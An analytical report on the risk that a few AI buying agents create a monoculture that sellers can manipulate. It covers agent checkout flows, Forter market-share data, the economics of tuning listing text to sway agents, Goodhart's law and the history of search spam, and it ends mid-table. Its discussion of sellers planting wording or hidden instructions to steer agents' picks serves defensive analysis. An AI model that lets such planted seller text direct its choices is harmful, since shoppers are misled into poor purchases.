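# Monoculture risk when millions of consumers delegate purchases to a few AI agents

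## What are buying agents, and how much do people buy through them?

A buying agent is an AI system that chooses a product for a person and may also place the order. OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok, and Muse, a personal assistant that Meta introduced in September 2026, can all act as buying agents. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to interpret requests and write replies. This is the agent's base model, and several agents may share one.

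Human shoppers notice and fall for different things, so a sales pitch that works on one may fail on another. An agent with millions of users reads a product's listing (its text, price, ratings and images) in much the same way for all of them. A seller who learns what sways that agent can therefore influence many users' purchases at once. This is the risk of a monoculture, a population whose members are so alike that one weakness affects nearly all of them. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field planted with the same variety.

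### One purchase, from request to payment

A shopper might ask ChatGPT for a large T-shirt under $40. This is the sample request on the website of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents.

Before a shopper types anything, a merchant who wants to sell through ChatGPT sends OpenAI a product feed, a file with the title, description, images, price and availability of everything on offer. The merchant writes nearly all of it. In *Agentic Commerce*, its documentation for merchants, OpenAI recommends sending the whole file once a day.

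When the request arrives, the agent first gathers candidates, a step that engineers call retrieval. It looks for T-shirts in the right size and below the price limit. Sellers provide the titles, descriptions, sizes and prices that the agent searches, so it may miss a shirt whose listing leaves out the size, however good the shirt is.

The next step is to rank the candidates. OpenAI tells merchants that some optional material improves a product's ranking, including images and other media, reviews and "performance signals". Customers write the reviews, but the merchant puts them in the feed.

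The agent's base model then reads the shopper's request and the listings near the top of the ranking, and either recommends a few shirts or picks one. Its input includes the sellers' text alongside the shopper's request and the standing instructions from the agent's maker, so a phrase in a product description can directly affect the choice.

Worldline's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a payment company's guide for merchants, describes how a shopper pays through ChatGPT. ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the merchant's system, which works out shipping and tax and returns the options. Once the shopper confirms, OpenAI sends the card details to a payment provider and gets back a token, a code that works for one payment only, with a maximum amount and an expiry date set by OpenAI. The merchant charges the card and handles any refund. The shirt has already been chosen by checkout, though the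 merchant still supplies some text, such as the names of the shipping options and any messages for the shopper.

So the seller influences every step, especially the first three. OpenAI asks for concise, factual descriptions, forbids deceptive practices and may remove a product or ban a seller. Much of the work that merchants put into their feeds is useful to everyone. For example, a listing that gives the fabric and exact size helps the agent find the right shirt. But merchants can edit the same fields to manipulate the agent, which means raising a product's rank without making the product better for the buyer or describing it more truthfully.

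### Recommending and ordering

Many agents choose a product but leave the person to buy it. State of AI Report's *Agentic commerce* distinguishes influence, where a model helps someone decide, from agentic checkout, where the agent completes the purchase.

AI shopping tools recommended products before they could buy them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Selling to AI*, Amazon launched its shopping assistant Rufus in February 2024, and Google rebuilt its shopping service around AI that October. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a website and complete a purchase on its own, and that September it opened a checkout inside ChatGPT. Agents that handle many tasks for a person, including shopping, reached the general public only in the autumn of 2026. Muse appeared that September, and OpenAI announced a rival line of assistants called "dots" on the 29th, as Bisaha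 noted in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026).

The two kinds of agent give sellers a similar incentive, which is to move up the agent's ranking, and sellers use the same product listing to do it. An agent that only recommends picks the handful of shirts, out of thousands, that the shopper sees, so a seller left off the list has no chance to persuade the shopper. An agent that places orders buys the shirt it ranks first.

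A shopper who gets a shortlist from an agent can still open the product page and reject a shirt that looks poorly made. If the agent also places the order, the shopper may not see the shirt until it arrives, unless the agent asks for confirmation first, as ChatGPT does. Without the shopper's review, there is one less safeguard against manipulation of the agent.

Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reported that agents respond less to online advertising that targets people. The investment firm Activant Capital gives the example of a person shopping for a blender, who may also buy a set of knives, while an agent sent for a blender buys only that and looks at no advertisements. If that holds, sellers have a reason to move money from advertising into the text that agents read.

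### Two ways to check out

An agent that places orders can pay through a commerce protocol, as in the T-shirt example. The protocol is an agreed format that the agent's system and the store's use to exchange the cart, address and payment. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes the protocol ChatGPT uses as an open standard from Stripe (a payment processor), OpenAI and Meta. Google has its own, the Universal Commerce Protocol.

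Alternatively, the agent can use the store's website as a person would, browsing, adding items to the cart, filling in forms and paying. This requires no agreement with the store, as long as the site does not block the agent. It also exposes the agent to more of the seller's material, because a web page can hold banners, badges, countdown clocks and anything else the seller chooses, in any order, whereas a feed has a fixed set of fields.

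Most agent orders now take this second route. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, counts agent orders at the merchants in its network. Its *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of these orders went through store pages and 20% through protocols in the week of 23 November. Store pages had only 15% in the week of 7 September. The shift came with Muse, which orders through store pages even though Meta helped create a protocol.

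Few companies handle these payments. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that Muse, Instinct and Grok all pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, and that Link served about 200 agents, up from about 70 in September. *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* (Yang) also puts Stripe in the lead. When agents share a payment system, one theft or outage could affect many of them. Sharing a wallet has little effect on which products the agents pick, though, because they use it only after choosing, so the number of agents on Link doesn't show how varied their choices are.

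### Which agents place the orders

Forter's figures are the most detailed available on which agents place the orders. The table shows each agent's share of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026 and over the 90 days from 1 September, with the average order over the 90 days.

| Agent | Share, 23–29 Nov | Share, 90 days | Average order | Checks out through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
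| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | $229 | Store pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | 15% | $283 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | $238 | Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | $235 | Store pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | $116 | Protocol |

Three agents placed 90% of the orders, and one placed more than half. That is a concentrated market, but the figures come from a single vendor, Forter. They cover only merchants that use Forter and agents that Forter can recognize, and agents that behave like human shoppers are harder to recognize. The figures also leave out recommendations, where the split between agents could be quite different.

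The ranking of agents is also recent. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September. Two weeks earlier, protocols had carried 85% of agent orders, and most of those were presumably ChatGPT's. By late November, a seller who had spent the summer tuning listings to ChatGPT would have seen four out of five agent orders come from elsewhere. An agent that dominates orders at one moment may not do so for years, although a seller can always retune its listings for the new leader.

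Market shares also don't establish a monoculture. Half the orders on Forter's network do come through a single agent, Muse, which differs between users only in what it knows about them. Whether Grok and ChatGPT add real variety depends on how differently they choose, which has to be tested by experiment. The useful measure is the effective number of targets, meaning how many equally used, wholly dissimilar agents would be as hard to sway as the actual mix, and it could be well below six.

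### How much people buy through them

People have bought very little through AI agents so far. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, the busiest days of the American shopping year, Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites this figure from a New York Times report of 1 December. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. The agent orders equal one dollar in 2,000 of that total, and their true share is lower if Stripe's business grew in the meantime. Forter puts the average agent order this season at $218, so $20 million comes to roughly 90,000 orders, but this is only a rough estimate because the two companies serve different merchants.

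The consulting firm Bain has a higher estimate. It puts agents at about 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*. The estimates may differ partly because Stripe counts only payments that pass through its own systems, and its wallet for agents works only in the United States and Canada. By either estimate, agents have well under 1% of the market.

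Purchases through agents are growing fast from this low base. Forter put agent orders over the long weekend at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Faisal reports from Stripe's data that agents spent 95% more on Black Friday than on the Friday before, and that a third of the shoppers who used one that day had never done so before. But Brian Stempeck of Evertune, a startup that tracks how AI models portray brands, told the Times that the growth was "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, answered that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that customers were coming back. The 197-fold increase started from almost nothing, so it can't settle their disagreement, and any figure for agents' share in 2028 or 2030 is a projection.

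More people use AI for shopping advice than for buying. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction for them. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI over the Black Friday weekend. Salesforce, a business software company, attributed about 20% of global online sales in the last full holiday season ($262 billion of $1.29 trillion) to the influence of AI and agents.

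That last number is a high estimate, since such counts can include any purchase in which AI played some part. Adobe's early data for the 2026 season showed AI referrals to retail sites up more than 150% from the year before, but Bain found that AI assistants bring less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. So for now, a seller who influences an agent is mostly influencing advice that a person will review before paying.

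Shoppers have some reason to be cautious about buying through agents. In the autumn of 2026, Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with each agent making 15 trips. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for games, even though no seller was trying to cause errors.

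### Which stores let agents in

Retailers influence which agents survive. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. The fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. Walmart has tried a compromise in which its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini.

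Stores are reluctant to admit outside agents because they would lose add-on sales, such as knives bought with a blender, and the browsing data behind their advertising business. A retailer's own agent avoids both losses, and Activant Capital points out that it starts with an advantage because the retailer already holds the product, price and stock data. Some stores also block agents by accident. Forter warns merchants that rules against automated traffic will stop both bots and the agents that operate store pages.

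All this probably favours agents that belong to a very large retailer, and agents whose makers are big enough to negotiate access or popular enough that stores won't risk refusing them. If a newcomer has neither advantage, stores may still block its agent, even if the agent is good. Shoppers at a single store may have fewer agents to choose from than the wider market offers, and just one if the retailer admits only its own.

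Amazon is the most important case. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website, and Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025. Spread evenly over the year, that is about $130 million every four days, more than six times what agents spent through Stripe over the Black Friday weekend. The assistant's role in those sales was mostly to give advice, but everyone who asked for it was advised by the same agent in the same store.

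## Why is a population of identical buyers a better target for sellers?

Suppose each buying agent has a 10% chance of a certain flaw, such as picking whichever product calls itself award-winning. The expected share of buyers harmed is 10% whether everyone uses the same agent or buyers divide evenly among ten agents whose flaws are unrelated. A shopper who can't tell which agents have the flaw runs the same risk in both markets.

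A shared agent that fails 10% of the time harms every buyer when it fails. If buyers instead use ten independent agents with the same failure rate, at least one agent fails 65% of the time, but half or more fail together only about once in 600 times, and all ten fail together only once in ten billion. A varied market therefore has more failures, but most of them are small.

A shopper buying one television has little reason to care whether a flaw in their AI agent also misled other people, but a company that makes good televisions cares a great deal, because it may survive losing a tenth of its sales for a season but not all of them.

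So far this report has assumed a 10% chance of failure whatever the market looks like. In practice sellers look for flaws, and they look harder when there is more to gain, which raises the expected harm too. In *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics paper on markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more of the market.

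### What a seller can earn

A seller's gain from manipulating agents is roughly:

**purchases × margin × shift in choice × share of buyers reached − cost of finding what works**

The purchases are all those agents make in the seller's product category while the trick works, and the margin is the seller's profit per sale. The shift in choice is how many percentage points the trick adds to the seller's share of those purchases among buyers whose agent falls for it.

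The share of buyers a seller reaches includes all users of the agent it tuned its text for, plus a fraction of the users of any other agent the text works on. That fraction, called the transfer, is the shift in the other agent's choices divided by the shift in the first agent's. If the transfer is 0.5, the text works half as well on the other agent, so half of that agent's users count.

A seller can find what works on an agent by rewriting its listing many times, running the agent on each version and recording what it picks. This costs about the same whether the agent has a thousand users or a hundred million. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of computer crime, separates attacks of this kind from those that take effort for each victim, which reach far fewer people. Tailoring a pitch to each human shopper takes effort per person and often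 isn't worth it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a comparable example from bank fraud, where the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open an account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

Data on computer attacks suggest that fixed costs discourage attackers from developing new attacks. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, predicts that if a new attack is expensive to develop, mass attackers will use only one weakness per version of a program, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of two million attack signatures supported all three predictions. A seller who behaved the same way would find one phrase that works on the leading agent and keep using it for as long as it was profitable.

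Suppose agents make 1,000,000 purchases in a category, the seller earns $10 on each sale, the trick shifts choices by 5 percentage points, and finding it costs $100,000.

| Market | Buyers reached by one attack | Gain before cost | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 100% | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Four equal agents, no transfer | 25% | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| Ten equal agents, no transfer | 10% | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
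| Ten equal agents, transfer of 0.5 | 55% | $275,000 | $175,000 |

An attack breaks even when it reaches 20% of buyers. With ten equal agents and no transfer between them, an attack reaches only 10%, so it loses money. A transfer of about 0.11 raises the reach to 20%, so even fairly weak similarity between the agents removes this protection.

Splitting the buyers among four agents gives no protection here, because each agent is worth attacking on its own. A seller could attack all four if it can show each one a different text, as it can when ChatGPT reads a product feed and Muse reads the store's pages. If the buyers were divided as agent orders were on Forter's network in late November, only Muse would be worth attacking without transfer. Grok, with 19%, would fall $5,000 short, and a transfer of just over 0.01 would make up the difference.

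The cost of finding a trick varies by flaw. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million. A single shared agent offers a gain of $500,000 and is worth attacking half the time, so the expected share of buyers exposed to manipulation is 50%. Each of ten separate agents offers $50,000 and is worth attacking 5% of the time, so the expected share is 5%. When sellers respond to the potential gain, the monoculture has ten times the expected exposure as well as a wider spread of outcomes.

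The formula measures the seller's gain, not the buyers' loss, which may be far smaller (if the agent swaps one decent T-shirt for another) or far larger (if it picks a faulty car seat). It also covers only one seller at a time. A consultant who finds wording that works for shirts, blenders and televisions can sell it in every category, so sellers who could never spend $100,000 themselves can still use it.

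The cost of gaming a system depends on the system's own past decisions, as Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*. An agent's maker can raise the cost by closing a loophole, for instance, or lower it by rewarding the same wording for so long that everyone learns it.

### Counting the targets

A researcher can calculate the effective number of targets from the agents' shares and the transfer between them. Write sᵢ for agent i's share of purchases and tᵢⱼ for the transfer from agent i to agent j. Then

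**effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of sᵢ × sⱼ × tᵢⱼ over all pairs of agents)**

The sum counts each pair of agents in both orders and includes each agent paired with itself, where the transfer is 1. If a seller tunes a text to the agent behind one randomly chosen purchase, the sum is the fraction of its full effect that the text can be expected to have on the agent behind a second randomly chosen purchase.

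Ten equally used agents with no transfer between them give a sum of 0.1 and an effective number of 10. With a transfer of 0.5 between each pair, the sum rises to 0.55 and the effective number falls to 1.8. If the agents are equally used and equally similar, the attack in the example is profitable whenever the effective number is below five, which is the $500,000 prize divided by the $100,000 cost.

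Forter's shares for 23 to 29 November give an effective number of about 2.8 assuming no transfer between agents, and about 1.5 assuming a transfer of 0.5 throughout. The shares for the whole 90 days give 3.2 with no transfer, so by this measure the market was more concentrated in that week than over the full period. Treating OpenAI's two agents as one makes almost no difference, because ChatGPT Agent places so few orders.

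With no transfer, the sum is just the squared shares added up. This is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index counts two companies' agents as fully separate even if both run on the same base model. That may be reasonable for judging price competition, but it can badly overstate how many different targets a seller faces.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they measure diversity, since a forest with ten species of pine is less varied than one with ten unrelated tree species. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of biodiversity, contains the same formula, with the similarity of two species in place of transfer. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) sets out properties that ecologists want from such a measure. Ten equally common and completely dissimilar species should score ten, and merging two identical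 species should not change the score. The effective number of targets has both properties.

A related measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, is the expected dissimilarity of two individuals picked at random. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) explains that two communities can be equally evenly divided among species and still differ on Rao's measure, because the species in one are more alike. If dissimilarity is 1 minus transfer, the effective number of targets is 1 ÷ (1 − Rao's entropy).

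The ecological version also suggests a way to estimate the number without a complete list of agents. *Entropy and Diversity* notes that it is enough to sample pairs at random, average their similarities and take the reciprocal. A researcher could do this with purchases by testing whether text tuned to the agent behind one purchase sways the agent behind another.

The analogy with ecology is limited because transfer between agents can be asymmetric. In ecology, a similarity matrix, the table of similarities between every pair of species, is symmetric by definition, as in *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009). But text tuned to Muse might work well on Grok while text tuned to Grok has no effect on Muse. The formula averages the two directions, although a seller can choose whichever works better.

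A seller can also choose the biggest agent. Tuning to Muse reaches 53% of the orders on Forter's network without transfer and 77% with a transfer of 0.5, as if there were only 1.9 or 1.3 equal targets, respectively. The effective number therefore understates the appeal of a dominant agent. It may also depend on the trick, because the same agents could respond very similarly to flattering adjectives but quite differently to hidden instructions.

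### Why a good ranking attracts manipulation

An agent can't wear a T-shirt to see whether it lasts, so it relies on signs of quality such as reviews, pictures and a detailed description. These may work well until sellers learn which signs count. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", an idea now known as Goodhart's law. If good shirts tend to have detailed descriptions and agents start to reward detail, makers of bad shirts will write detailed descriptions too, and detail will become a less reliable sign of quality.

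In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that choosing by a measure can go wrong. The adversarial form fits sellers best. In it, someone with different goals manipulates a measure, knowing that others will use it to choose. The regressional form needs no manipulation. An agent's score for a product is its quality plus some error, so the product with the highest score is usually overrated as well as good. Under a monoculture, the same error sends everyone to the same overrated product, while different agents may make different errors.

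The harm from this depends on how large the errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when very large gaps between measure and goal are common enough, optimizing the measure further can damage the goal. With smaller gaps, the extra effort may only be useless. If wording can raise a shirt's score only slightly, the top-ranked shirt is probably still a decent buy, but if a certain phrase can send any shirt to the top, the agent may do worse the more closely it follows its own scores.

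Computer scientists call this contest strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may then alter what the Jury sees. The Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant as they were before the change.

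Their example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success well until parents start buying books in bulk to get their children in. The school can allow for this in advance. Suppose that having 100 books at home does mark a promising pupil, and that a place is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If the school demands 150 books, families that began with more than 100 will buy enough to qualify, and the rest will find it too expensive. The school admits the right pupils, but many of their parents have to buy books that nobody reads.

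Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to construct such rules when the cost of a change has a fairly simple form, and proved that the problem is computationally intractable for costs in general. They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers had misjudged the spammers' costs.

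Sellers have to pay to discover the agent's rule because its maker hasn't published it. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Anyone can ask a popular agent shopping questions and see what it picks.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, calculate how much people will spend on gaming a prediction formula. People spend more on inflating a feature when the formula gives it more weight, and if the cost of inflating it grows with the square of the inflation, spending grows with the square of the weight. If one formula is replaced with the average of two that rely on entirely different features, each feature's weight halves and spending on it falls to a quarter. There are now twice as many features, so total spending falls by half. Averaging two identical formulas leaves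 spending unchanged.

Hennessy and Goodhart model a single forecaster, but a seller whose one listing has to please two equally popular agents is in much the same position. By the same arithmetic, ten agents that rely on different features would cut the spending to a tenth. In this model even a second agent helps, whereas in the $100,000 example nothing improves until there are more than five agents. Which is more realistic depends on whether sellers mostly pay for a one-off discovery or for effort that they can increase gradually.

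### Informing an agent or fooling it

Sellers can appeal to an agent without gaming it. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) distinguishes gaming, which leaves the correct classification unchanged, from strategic improvement, which makes people better candidates. A shirt maker that switches to stronger fabric because agents read reviews about holes has improved its product. Adding the exact chest measurement to a listing informs the agent without changing the shirt, while adding "experts' top choice" when no expert has seen the shirt only manipulates the ranking.

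Identical buyers also increase the reward for honest effort. If a single agent serves everyone and recognizes strong fabric, better fabric wins sales across the whole market. Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist uninformative advertising and steer demand towards better products, which would encourage firms to invest in quality. A large population of identical buyers therefore raises the reward for anything that influences the agent, and buyers gain or lose depending on whether it is cheaper for sellers to influence it through quality or wording.

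Honest sellers may have to game the buying agent too. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites research showing that rules made robust to gaming can force even qualified people, like the parents with more than 100 books, to spend money on gaming them. The research also shows that results are unfair when some people can game the rule more easily than others. For this reason, *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) rates a rule by its accuracy minus the extra effort it demands of those who deserved to pass. A buying agent could pick the right shirt every time and still score badly by this measure if every shirt maker had to hire a consultant to be considered.

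### One operator can defend everyone

The main objection to this argument is that defence also has a fixed cost, which a large operator can spread over more buyers. A company with a hundred million users can pay a team to attack its own agent all year. It sees when the same odd phrase appears in thousands of listings, and it can compare the agent's picks with returns and complaints. When it repairs a flaw, it protects all its users at once. Ten small operators must each find the flaw with less money and data, and the slowest operator's customers stay exposed the longest.

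In the illustrative market, a 5-point shift misdirects 50,000 purchases. If each one costs the shopper $5 in value, shoppers lose $250,000 in total. A defence that prevents all of it for $100,000 is worth buying for an operator that serves the whole market, but not for any of ten operators with $25,000 at stake each.

This assumes that the operator loses as much as its users do. If shoppers seldom notice a poor pick, or have no other agent to switch to, the operator may bear only a fraction of their loss. If that fraction is below 40%, the same defence costs the operator more than it saves. A dominant operator may therefore have less reason to pay for defence, even though it can afford it.

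Computer security offers a way to work out how good the defence must be. In 2008 the researcher Adam O'Donnell tried to explain why malware writers left Apple's Macs alone. He assumed that Mac users ran no antivirus software and that everyone else ran software that caught 80% of new attacks, so an attack on the larger group would reach only a fifth of it. Macs would then become an equally attractive target once there were a fifth as many of them as other computers, or about 17% of all computers.

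Macs had only about 11% of the market when the Flashback trojan infected some 700,000 of them in April 2012, as ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) recounts. A likely reason, given in Andy Greenberg's Forbes article from that month (copied on MacSurfer), is that better antivirus software on Windows had made Macs a more attractive target. With a detection rate of 93%, the threshold falls to 6.5%. One outbreak can't confirm the formula, though, and O'Donnell acknowledged that it ignores the cost of switching targets. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that criminals could buy ready-made tools for attacking Windows but had to build their own for Macs.

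The same comparison works for buying agents. Suppose one large operator blocks some fraction of manipulation and ten small ones block none. If text doesn't transfer between agents, an attack on a small agent reaches 10% of buyers, so the large agent is the poorer target only if it blocks more than 90%. If the transfer is 0.5, an attack tuned to any small agent reaches 55% of buyers, and the large operator needs to block only more than 45%. The objection is therefore strongest when agents are so alike that using different ones protects buyers very little. To make the $100,000 attack unprofitable, and not just less attractive than attacking a small agent, the large operator has to block 80%.

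A fast repair can make an attack unprofitable, as a high blocking rate can. If the million purchases are spread evenly over a year, a seller who has swayed the single shared agent needs 73 days to earn back its $100,000, so any earlier fix leaves it with a loss. Apple took 48 days to close the weakness behind the Flashback trojan after Oracle, which maintains the underlying software, had released a fix, though Apple's patch also removed the trojan. In the example, 48 days would be fast enough. But real purchases bunch up before Christmas, and a seller who knows of a flaw can wait until Black Friday to use it. The repair also has to close the weakness itself, not just ban one phrase, because a seller who can find a new phrase for $5,000 will earn that back within four days.

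## What happened when websites all had one search engine to please?

Since the early 2000s, people in most countries have found web pages mainly through Google, so a website owner who learned how to rank highly on Google could reach nearly all of those people at once. Changing web pages to rank higher in a search engine is usually called search engine optimization, or SEO.

Some search engine optimization (SEO) helps everyone. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) gives the example of using words that ordinary people search for instead of industry jargon. The rest is manipulation, which search companies call spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005) sorts spam by what it inflates, which can be a page's relevance (how well its text matches a query) or its importance (how popular it is on the web as a whole).

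### Keyword stuffing

Early search engines judged pages mostly by their words. A standard measure, TF-IDF, multiplies the share of a page's words that match the query by how rare the matching word is across all pages. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of 40 pages, so the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. If the owner adds "apple" ten more times, it makes up 16 of 40 words and the score doubles to 4, though a reader learns nothing more about apples.

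Some spammers practiced keyword stuffing by pasting whole dictionaries into a page so that it would turn up for rare queries, where it had few competitors. Others scattered search terms through copied news articles to get past filters that detected plain repetition. Such text puts visitors off, so spammers hid it, for example in white letters on a white background. They also used cloaking, in which a website sends one page to the search engine and a different one to people.

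Search engines responded partly by giving up on signals that site owners abused. One was the keyword tag, which lists a page's topics but isn't shown to visitors. Owners misused these tags so heavily that by 2005 search engines gave them little or no weight, which made honest owners' tags useless too.

### Links as votes

Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), presented a prototype of Google that covered at least 24 million pages and made heavy use of the links between them. Its best-known score, PageRank, treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. Imagine someone who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there:

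**PageRank = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × (sum of each linking page's PageRank ÷ its number of links)**

Here N is the number of pages on the web, and the sum covers every page that links to the one in question.

Links are harder to fake than words because they normally come from other people's websites, but spammers can build websites of their own to supply them. In the best design for such a link farm, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, every other page links to one target page, the target links back to all of them, and no page links outside the farm. By the formula above, a farm of 1,000 pages gives its target about 460 times the score of an average page, even if no outside site links to the target. The farm also multiplies any score the target gets from outside links by about 3.6, because the score circulates inside the farm.

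Most spammers could not have afforded a farm like this a few years earlier, but by 2005 domain names and web hosting had become so cheap that such farms were very common. Spammers also swapped links, posted them in blog comments, and bought expired domain names to profit from old links that still pointed there.

Spam sites reached high into the rankings. Researchers examined 748 websites from the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, sampling evenly across 20 levels of PageRank, and found that 18% were spam. Even in the second-highest level, which held only 665 sites, almost 20% of the sample was spam. One remedy was to trace links outward from websites known to be reputable, since reputable pages seldom link to spam.

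A company could also pay other websites to link to it. In February 2011 The New York Times reported that J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, had benefited from paid links. According to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney's Google search secrets* (2011), Penney was the top result for "living room furniture" at 7 p.m. on a Wednesday and number 68 by 9 p.m., after Google reduced its rankings. At ten results to a page, it fell from the first page to the seventh. Penney fired its search consultants, SearchDex, and said it was disappointed by Google's decision.

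The case shows a strength and a weakness of having a single powerful operator. Google could undo the retailer's high ranking almost at once for everyone who used its search engine. But a large retailer had reached the top of the results for an ordinary shopping query with a well-known trick, and a newspaper rather than Google exposed it.

### Panda and Penguin

Content farms made money from search visitors without hidden words or paid links, by publishing huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. eWeek named Demand Media's eHow as a chief target of Google's response, although the site had solid articles as well as poor ones.

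That response, later known as Panda, came in February 2011. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said that the update would lower the rankings of websites that copied others or added little of value, and that it noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. Google had been working on the problem for more than a year. It could check the result against a browser extension it had just released, which let people block websites from their search results. Panda demoted 84% of the few dozen websites that people blocked most.

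In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to everyone searching in English and began using the blocking data in the ranking itself where it was confident. That affected about another 2% of American queries. Search Engine Land's *Lookback* notes that Panda hit websites of all sizes and many industries, not only content farms. A business that depended on visitors from Google could lose many of them without changing anything on its site.

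Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google said it would noticeably affect about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, because some languages had more spam. Far fewer people search in Polish than in English, so smaller markets don't necessarily have less spam. Google refused to disclose Penguin's signals in case people gamed them, but optimizers could still compare the pages that rose in the rankings with those that fell.

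Websites could make money by ranking well. Fortune (2024) valued the search engine optimization (SEO) industry at $76 billion in 2023, and many spammers earned their money from affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a visitor clicks through and buys something. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann et al., 2024) cites an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of SEO.

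### When a defence becomes a competition case

Google's list of banned practices has kept growing. The version from November 2026 still covers keyword stuffing, hidden text, cloaking, link exchanges and expired domains, all of which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had described 21 years earlier. Google has made these tricks less profitable but evidently hasn't ended them.

In 2024 Google added a rule against scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The rule applies whether AI, people or both wrote the pages (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*). Another rule that year dealt with "parasite SEO", where a company places its material on a respected website to benefit from that site's reputation. An example in Google's policy is a page about the "best casinos" on a medical website.

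News publishers objected to this second rule because many of them earn money from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews. A penalty from one of Google's human reviewers could remove such a section from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a case that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Google's global turnover. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google agreed to stop applying these penalties to searches in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein from 30 August 2026. In those countries Google may still rank these sections separately from the rest of the website, so that casino pages, for example, compete with other casino pages.

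The maker of a dominant buying agent could face the same difficulty. If it removes sellers for manipulation, some of them will lose most of their sales, and a regulator may ask whether the removal was fair. A single large operator is attractive because it can fix problems centrally and quickly, and this scrutiny could slow it down.

### How long the repairs lasted

Bevendorff and colleagues ran 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected the top 20 results for each query from each engine, once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they also ran the queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

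| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that looked like product reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent websites | 4 of 45 | 14 of 62 | 19 of 62 | 1 of 30 |

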